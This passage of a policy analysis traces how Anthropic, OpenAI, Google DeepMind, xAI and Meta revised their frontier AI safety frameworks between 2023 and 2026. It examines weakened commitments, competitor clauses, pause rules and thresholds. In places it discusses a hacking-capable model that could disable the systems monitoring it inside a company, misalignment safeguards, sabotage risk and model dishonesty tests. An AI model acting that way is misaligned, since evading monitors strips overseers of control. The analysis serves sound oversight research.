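The other explanation is decoupling, which Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. A decoupled organisation shows outsiders formal rules but works differently in practice, so it would have reason to advertise new safeguards and say less about the ones it had loosened. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits this account but does not infer intent, since the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they have designed. The evidence for decoupling is thin because the difference depends heavily on one company and on the strict reading. The study also compares only texts, so it has no evidence on whether practice differed from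 them.

The two explanations have different consequences for precedent. If staff know that the company quietly loosened a promise, they can cite that decision when they want to loosen another. Nobody can cite a change that nobody noticed, but it may still affect the next revision, because whoever drafts that revision starts from the weaker text.

### Whether companies loosen more each time

If each weakening made the next one easier, companies might weaken a growing share of their commitments. Three companies have enough traced revisions to check this. In the table below, "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or relocated.

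| Revision | Share of changes that weakened a commitment | Share of all earlier commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 82% | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 93% | 56 of 69 (81%) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 100% | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 74% | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 38% | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 100% | 1 of 42 (2%) |
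| xAI, August 2025 | 63% | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| xAI, December 2025 | 25% | 1 of 43 (2%) |
| xAI, June 2026 | 71% | 24 of 48 (50%) |

The companies did not all loosen their commitments steadily with each revision. Anthropic loosened more in its second big rewrite than in its first, and then changed very little. DeepMind's share fell by half, and xAI alternated between major rewrites and minor edits. The last column is a better guide than the percentages, which can look dramatic when there are very few changes. For example, Anthropic's 100 percent in April 2026 refers to four commitments.

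The series also has gaps. Zhu didn't trace two smaller Anthropic revisions from 2025 or DeepMind's first revision, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each revised only once.

This is evidence against the idea that commitments weaken at every revision, but not against every precedent effect. An earlier weakening may make a later one easier to approve, even if the company doesn't want one at every revision. A company that has weakened most of its commitments also has fewer left to weaken.

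Reporting habits show no common trend either. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent between its two rewrites, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. xAI is the most consistent company. It has never published an account of a revision, so no earlier lapse can explain the habit.

### What the changes look like

These totals don't show how much the individual changes differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the scoring, so the researchers could see how the changes between versions affected the scores.

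In February 2025 xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, which are outside experts who try to defeat a system's protections. In August it said only that it "may also provide vetted and qualified external red teams" with unredacted versions of its publications. Reading those publications would not test the safeguards, and the researchers lowered xAI's score for outside verification. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI also replaced a numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The limit had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before deployment.

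DeepMind also removed the numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Until September 2025, a model reached the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new text refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one applies only to a model that "has been used" to do so. Under a literal reading, a model can no longer reach the threshold until the acceleration has happened, which makes the threshold much less useful as a warning. This edit may matter more than the removal of "2x" from the same sentence, which is the change critics usually quote. The "2x" was only an example, and Zhu's own rules treat examples as illustrative.

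In its changelog, Meta openly announced one of the most striking changes, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach its "high" risk threshold. The practical difference is smaller than these headings suggest. Under the 2025 version, staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the 2026 version forbids external deployment unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards achieve this even under attack. Still, the default has moved from withholding a dangerous model to releasing it once the safeguards are good enough. Zhu classed the change as a weakening with some strengthening.

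Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. xAI may not have cancelled any tests when it deleted its promise of outside testing, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that promise.

### Replacing a file without a new version number

Zhu found only trivial edits, such as a corrected surname at DeepMind and different dashes at OpenAI, in most of the nine files that companies replaced without changing the version number. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped it identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged that this didn't alter a commitment.

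Only one of the nine, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, contained material changes. Meta published it on 3 February 2025 and by 28 March had replaced it with a different text, still labelled version 1.1. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled them. Meta also changed the trigger for the rule against release from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario".

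Readers cannot check Anthropic's account of the changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that deals with legal requirements. The changelog describes four versions published between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three.

### How the competitor clause developed

Several companies measure their own risk against what rivals are doing, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry. The competitor clause is the most direct example. It is also a good place to look for imitation because it appeared at different companies on known dates.

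Under its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, which was nearly the opposite of a competitor clause. A footnote explained that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy did allow for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. The example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. An ordinary commercial rival would not have met this description. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

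Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The exception had covered a rogue state, and it now covered any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" that had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote contained no promise to stay safer than the rival. None of the changelog's eleven entries on the 2024 revision mentions the footnote.

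In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause, which is stricter than Anthropic's footnote. Besides meeting the three conditions described earlier, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has already built or released the dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could use its footnote when a rival was only close to doing so. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI listed the clause in its changelog but described it as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk that a company's own model adds to existing risk.

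Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release could make an ordinary approval easier without any public notice.

Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with the third version of its safety framework. According to Zhu, this version lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides whether to deploy a model, which the second version did not.

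Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (February 2026), reversed the default. It separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a pause by one careful developer might leave careless ones to set the pace. An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in relation to competitors. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay until it can. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

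Under the 2024 policy, the required safeguards stayed in force if Anthropic didn't know what its rivals were doing. The 2026 policy's promises to delay apply only when the evidence about rivals is clear or strong. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will use its best judgement in those cases.

Version 3.0 also introduced checks that the 2024 footnote lacked. If Anthropic thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the small-share argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

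### Precedent or imitation

On this one subject, Anthropic's policy loosened step by step, from an emergency exception to a footnote about rivals, then to a new default. This fits Volokh's point that people rarely fight small changes. But competition may also have grown more intense between 2023 and 2026, and the texts aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. There is no sign that Anthropic used the footnote to argue for the later change. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic said its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and did not mention the exception.

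Imitation between companies is also plausible. OpenAI's clause came six months after Anthropic's footnote, and its drafters had very probably read the document containing the footnote, since OpenAI credits Anthropic for two internal reports that come from the same revision.

The dates alone don't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. They do rule out the reverse, since Anthropic's footnote appeared in 2024 and OpenAI's clause in 2025. But Karnofsky had proposed a similar exception in September 2024, a month before the footnote, so both companies may have drawn on an existing discussion. They may also have reacted separately to the same worry about less careful rivals. OpenAI's conditions are different and mostly stricter, so the wording doesn't suggest copying, though OpenAI may still have taken the idea from Anthropic and tightened it.

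A competitor clause does not lower any safeguard until a company uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". Drafts of the clauses or their writers' recollections would be better evidence of imitation than dates. An explicit acknowledgement would be better still, and OpenAI gave one for its two reports but not for its competitor clause.

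## Case history: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other large developer and explains its changes at greater length, so its record is useful for studying links between successive exceptions. Until 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy was based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level was a set of safeguards, and more dangerous models required a higher level. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

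| Date | Earlier commitment | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Run full tests every three months | Run full tests every six months |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of the safeguards |
| May 2025 | Protect model weights from all insiders except the most skilled ones working for a state | Protect them only from less sophisticated insiders |
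| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay such models in two situations that depend on rivals |

### October 2024: four shortfalls

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy. It reported the round of tests that finished three days late, the sixfold safety margin that it could not measure, and two other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without first amending the policy, as one reading of it required. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

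Anthropic dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it changed its practice instead, by keeping track of such gaps. The company judged that all four had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and a better way to track compliance.

Outsiders knew about the shortfalls only because Anthropic disclosed them. If a company expects criticism for every shortfall it discloses, it has a reason to disclose fewer of them.

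The October 2024 revision also loosened two larger commitments. In the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help automatically required ASL-3. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers only more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that these abilities would not require ASL-3 at the level it first had in mind. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside analysis of the revision, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

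Anthropic also changed its commitment to pause. In 2023 it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the 2024 text, if the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use quicker or simpler interim measures, provided they gave the same level of assurance. It had to restrict the model more severely only if those measures fell short.

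Anthropic said it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and the commitment did remain in the written policy. In practice, however, if the required safeguards were not ready, the company would now first turn to a substitute, and its own executives would decide whether the substitute was adequate. Anthropic did not list this change in the changelog.

### March 2025: the promise to define ASL-4

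The 2023 policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels to be defined later. To avoid postponing this indefinitely, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and tests that would give early warning of them.

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped the promise about tests. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, so working out tests level by level would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research in two.

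Seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and a journalist pointed out that ASL-4 still had no public definition. The company replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, and later that the current one did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered early-warning tests. Each side was partly right, because Anthropic had stated when it would need ASL-4 but not how it would test whether a model was close to that point, or what most of the safeguards would be. In February 2026 Anthropic described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

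Anthropic removed the promise seven weeks before it fell due, so it was complying with its amended policy when Opus 4 came out. Arguably, it had also not yet "reached" ASL-3, because it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. But the promise was meant for this situation, so that the company would not reach one level without knowing what the next involved, and removing it had much the same result as missing the deadline.

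Anthropic stated the amendment plainly in the changelog at the back of the policy. Its website summary of version 2.1 mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the old promise it replaced, so the change was harder for an outsider to notice there.

### May 2025: which insiders count

ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to resist. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all other "sophisticated insiders".

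Anthropic's reasoning differed for the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. For weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for everyone who uses it, than through theft, and thought few employees would be capable of theft anyway. For a model that could automate research, its main worry was that the model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which wouldn't require anyone to steal it.

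An AI safety researcher outside the company objected the day after the launch. Anthropic counted an employee as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders could not tell how many people that included. If it included most of the technical staff, the exclusion was large. The exclusion might also weaken protection against ordinary criminals, who often break in by hijacking an employee's account. A model able to automate a junior researcher's work would be well worth stealing, because it could speed up a less careful developer.

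The researcher was also suspicious of the timing. A last-minute change could mean that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when the company decided Opus 4 needed it. The researcher acknowledged innocent explanations too. For example, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up.

One person replied that companies often understand a risk properly only when it is close, so an honest company will sometimes find out late that a requirement is too strict. But the same person added that outsiders can't distinguish this from a biased judgement, and that even a short public comment period would help. The researcher broadly agreed, and thought people should by default consider it somewhat bad to weaken a rule just as it starts to apply. A more cynical reader took the episode as confirmation that a company will always edit its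 policy to suit the model it wants to release. However, Anthropic published a redline of the amendment, which suggests it was not trying to hide the change.

Later evidence supports part of the researcher's suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In February 2026 he wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some believed it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it was never meant to, and he thought the company probably met that lower requirement without some of the special measures it had built. The footnote adopted the easier reading just before the standard took effect. This does not show that Anthropic was ever in breach, because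 it had complied all along under the easier reading.

When Anthropic reviewed the policy's successes in 2026, it counted ASL-3 as a standard that "did prove feasible". It did not mention that it had narrowed the standard in the process. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary, went through the company's list of what had gone well and badly and added that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

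### February 2026: version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic introduced its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains that sentence. The company's firm promises now cover what it already does or expects to be able to do alone, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. More demanding measures, such as security that could withstand state hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry. The promises to delay a model now depend on what rivals are doing.

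To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of document in version 3.0. The first is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, which always includes models doing large-scale research on their own. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. The second, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", though it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

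Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that biological risks were low but could not show that they were high. Approaching a threshold had therefore not persuaded other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cited described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to satisfy, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

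Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, and he made a longer case for it in his own name. He had never regarded a voluntary pause as a core aim of these policies. He wanted targets that a company would be embarrassed to miss, and ASL-3 had worked that way for jailbreak resistance. That work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave the people responsible for it a reason to insist on that help.

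ASL-4 had no such effect. Most people took it to require protecting model weights from states, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope they would not need ASL-4 soon.

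Karnofsky also thought the old rule put pressure on the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause alone, so everyone had a strong incentive to find that the model had not. He did not believe the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. This problem is serious for any if-then commitment in which the company does its own testing. One solution is to remove the requirement to slow down or pause, but Anthropic could also have kept it and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

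Karnofsky's case was partly about precedent. Anthropic could have kept the old text until it blocked a release, then used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. He expected this to alarm nobody and to teach other developers that they could scrap a safety commitment once it became inconvenient enough. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain the change fully. He also objected to treating every loosening as dishonourable, and wanted people to judge each change only on whether it was good.

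Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They compared keeping the commitment to pause and actually pausing, keeping it but using the exception, and dropping it openly. They thought pausing would mean falling behind, while using the exception would reward Anthropic for arguing that it added little to the overall risk. That left dropping the commitment openly, which they considered more honest. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

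Williams and Freund still worried that a model with unacceptable risks is now more likely to reach the public, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and decides what to redact, so they said it is "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report both covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information. They suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

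Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold for AI research, leaving only a much higher one. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". By the time the threshold was removed, Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The new Risk Reports continue some of that work, so Anthropic still does much of what the threshold would have required, but it no longer has to make the affirmative case.

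### Whether the pause was ever unconditional

Many critics regarded version 3.0 as a broken promise. A second post in the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* series described it as breaking promises that people had relied on "when making important decisions". Others thought Anthropic had never made such a promise. Williams and Freund pointed to the 2024 footnote about rivals, which made all the commitments "conditional in principle". Karnofsky added that the company had always been able to revise the policy. But he accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

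At least one outsider recalled many conversations in which employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on those promises.

I think the critics read the old text more accurately. Even the wider 2024 exception applied only if a rival posed a serious risk to the world, so anyone who expected the company to pause despite ordinary commercial competition had understood the policy correctly. They would have been wrong only if they assumed the policy could not change. Anthropic never hid its power to amend the policy, but people who plan their careers around a promise are unlikely to think that power includes removing the central part.

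### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months, and some of the changes made it stricter. Version 3.2 made outside review possible in more cases, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose in general terms when it has redacted a public Risk Report. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require a pause, but this statement of intent doesn't oblige the company to take any particular action.

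Other changes loosened the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and presented this as a check because staff could object if the public version hid too much. Version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 employees see the complete report, while the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but Anthropic had offered this safeguard in February and narrowed it in July.

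Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI-accelerated research repeatedly. Version 3.1 made clear that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but not whether to compare that pace with earlier progress or with what it would have been without AI's help. Suppose capabilities improved by ten points last year and improve by ten again this year, but would have improved by only five this year without AI's help. AI has doubled this year's pace, yet progress is no faster than last year. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which faster progress leads to even faster progress.

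Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR later thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. The timing resembles that of May 2025, but this amendment probably made little difference because it excluded the case where progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The company's policy page listed no newer version by 12 November.

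### The first hard tests

Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic can meet the current policy's threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two ordinary years' worth of progress in one year. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

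In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted report, thought the public version understated this figure. It calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is consistent with "less than 2", but someone reading the public version would probably not guess that the company was so close to the threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

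Anthropic next made statements in its prospectus for a stock market listing, which it revised twice. In October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

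Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing on, among other things, forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. The prospectus does not identify the models Anthropic has in mind or quantify the acceleration the company expects.

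Even so, acting on a forecast is the more cautious choice. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for benchmark results will respond late.

Before version 3.0, the same announcement would have had far more serious consequences for Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy defined the higher of its two thresholds for AI research as a doubling of the pace. By Karnofsky's account, declaring that a model had crossed that threshold would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He wrote in February that this might happen within two years, and the announcement came less than nine months later. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold applied to a particular model and the new one allows for expected progress.

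The following measures under the current policy are mainly plans. Anthropic is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, to carry out ambitious security research, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them.

Anthropic had already met a version of that last goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons safeguards, compared the system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but this is some evidence that it takes goals seriously even when missing them would not force it to delay a model.

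The announcement may also affect the promises about rivals, because they apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 using the same threshold. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

Karnofsky had argued that a company would assess its models more honestly if an unwelcome result did it less harm. The November announcement fits that prediction, because Anthropic made it before the evidence from existing models was conclusive. But in February 2026 Anthropic had already removed the main reason to fear such a result, which was also the main protection the threshold provided.

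### Whether earlier exceptions led to later ones

In its published explanations, Anthropic never uses an earlier exception to justify a later one. The May 2025 footnote comes closest, because it widened an exclusion already in the policy. The 2024 footnote about rivals had similarly widened the 2023 emergency exception. In both cases Anthropic only had to extend an existing exception, which is easier than arguing for a new one.

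Anthropic has also reused its reasoning. In 2024 it concluded from its shortfalls that the policy needed more flexibility, and in 2026 it rejected specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". The argument that one developer should not hold back alone has also appeared outside the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted the whole industry to act. Each decision may have made the next easier to defend, but the same people may simply have held the same opinions throughout.

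Karnofsky's account is the best evidence about the order of events. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before the amendments of March and May, so neither amendment can have given him the idea. They might have made his colleagues more willing to accept it, but he described a laborious process that took about a year, and it would probably have gone faster if earlier exceptions had weakened resistance inside the company. The October 2024 revision came before he began pushing for the rewrite and could have had some influence.

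Several of the changes came just as a rule was about to apply or just after Anthropic had failed to meet it. This timing is suggestive, but an honest correction, commercial pressure and a precedent effect would all produce it. A company is most likely to discover that a rule is badly written at these times, and it also has the most to gain from escaping the rule.

In two other decisions, Anthropic chose the more cautious option. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 without having established that Opus 4 needed it, and in November 2026 it declared a threshold met when it could have continued to call the evidence uncertain. If each exception had made the next one easier, Anthropic would have had little reason to do either. But neither decision required it to stop developing a model, so they don't show how it would have acted if the old pause commitment had still been in force.

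## Case history: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its first Critical model

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before any of its models had triggered it. OpenAI still had a similar rule in August 2026, when it found that a model in development might have reached Critical, the top danger level in its Preparedness Framework. The rule required OpenAI to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest, announced that it would revise the framework, and released the model 27 days after the first warning.

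### From four risk levels to two

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if the rating was high or lower. OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
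| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | For a Critical model, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; the risk during development must also be sufficiently low |

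OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had no practical role in its work. But "medium" had also been the ceiling for release, and the 2025 text has no such ceiling. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI reasonably called its old method of retesting a model with its safeguards switched on "flawed". A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such a test, even though anyone who gets past the refusals can still use the ability. The new condition addresses the risk more directly, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when OpenAI has failed to meet it.

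OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, as it openly states in the changelog. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles persuasion through its usage policies, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. A model could therefore become extremely persuasive without triggering any requirement in the framework.

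In a less conspicuous change that turned out to matter more, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts and kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked area. One of the other parts, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "research category" because it considered its understanding of the threat too immature for formal tracking. It measures tracked areas at every release the framework covers, but for research categories it promises mainly to study the threat and develop better tests.

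### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. It completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI lacked definitive proof that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

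The 2025 framework requires three kinds of protection for such a model: security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment" because a model skilled at hacking could disable the systems that monitor it inside the company.

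The Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs changes to safety policies, complained that this third kind was missing. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI did monitor its employees' use of the model, but not immediately, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. The dispute was therefore mainly over whether the framework required anything better.

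OpenAI said it did not. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

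The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable, since whoever wrote the risk column was evidently thinking about the two abilities together. But an appendix lists several arguments OpenAI could use to show that a model is adequately protected against misalignment, and the first is that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI would have had little reason to include that argument if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy.

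On the plainer reading, OpenAI must show in a safeguards report that the model lacks autonomy, and the appendix suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. On OpenAI's reading, a model without demonstrated autonomy needs no such report. The difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

The evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work, while the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but it did not treat uncertainty about autonomy the same way.

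Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated it before the release. The Midas Project made a similar point. Updating the text first would have been better, because a company that discovers an ambiguity while preparing a launch has an interest in how it is resolved, and outsiders cannot check what the drafters intended. OpenAI did disclose its reading when it published the system card, and promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions.

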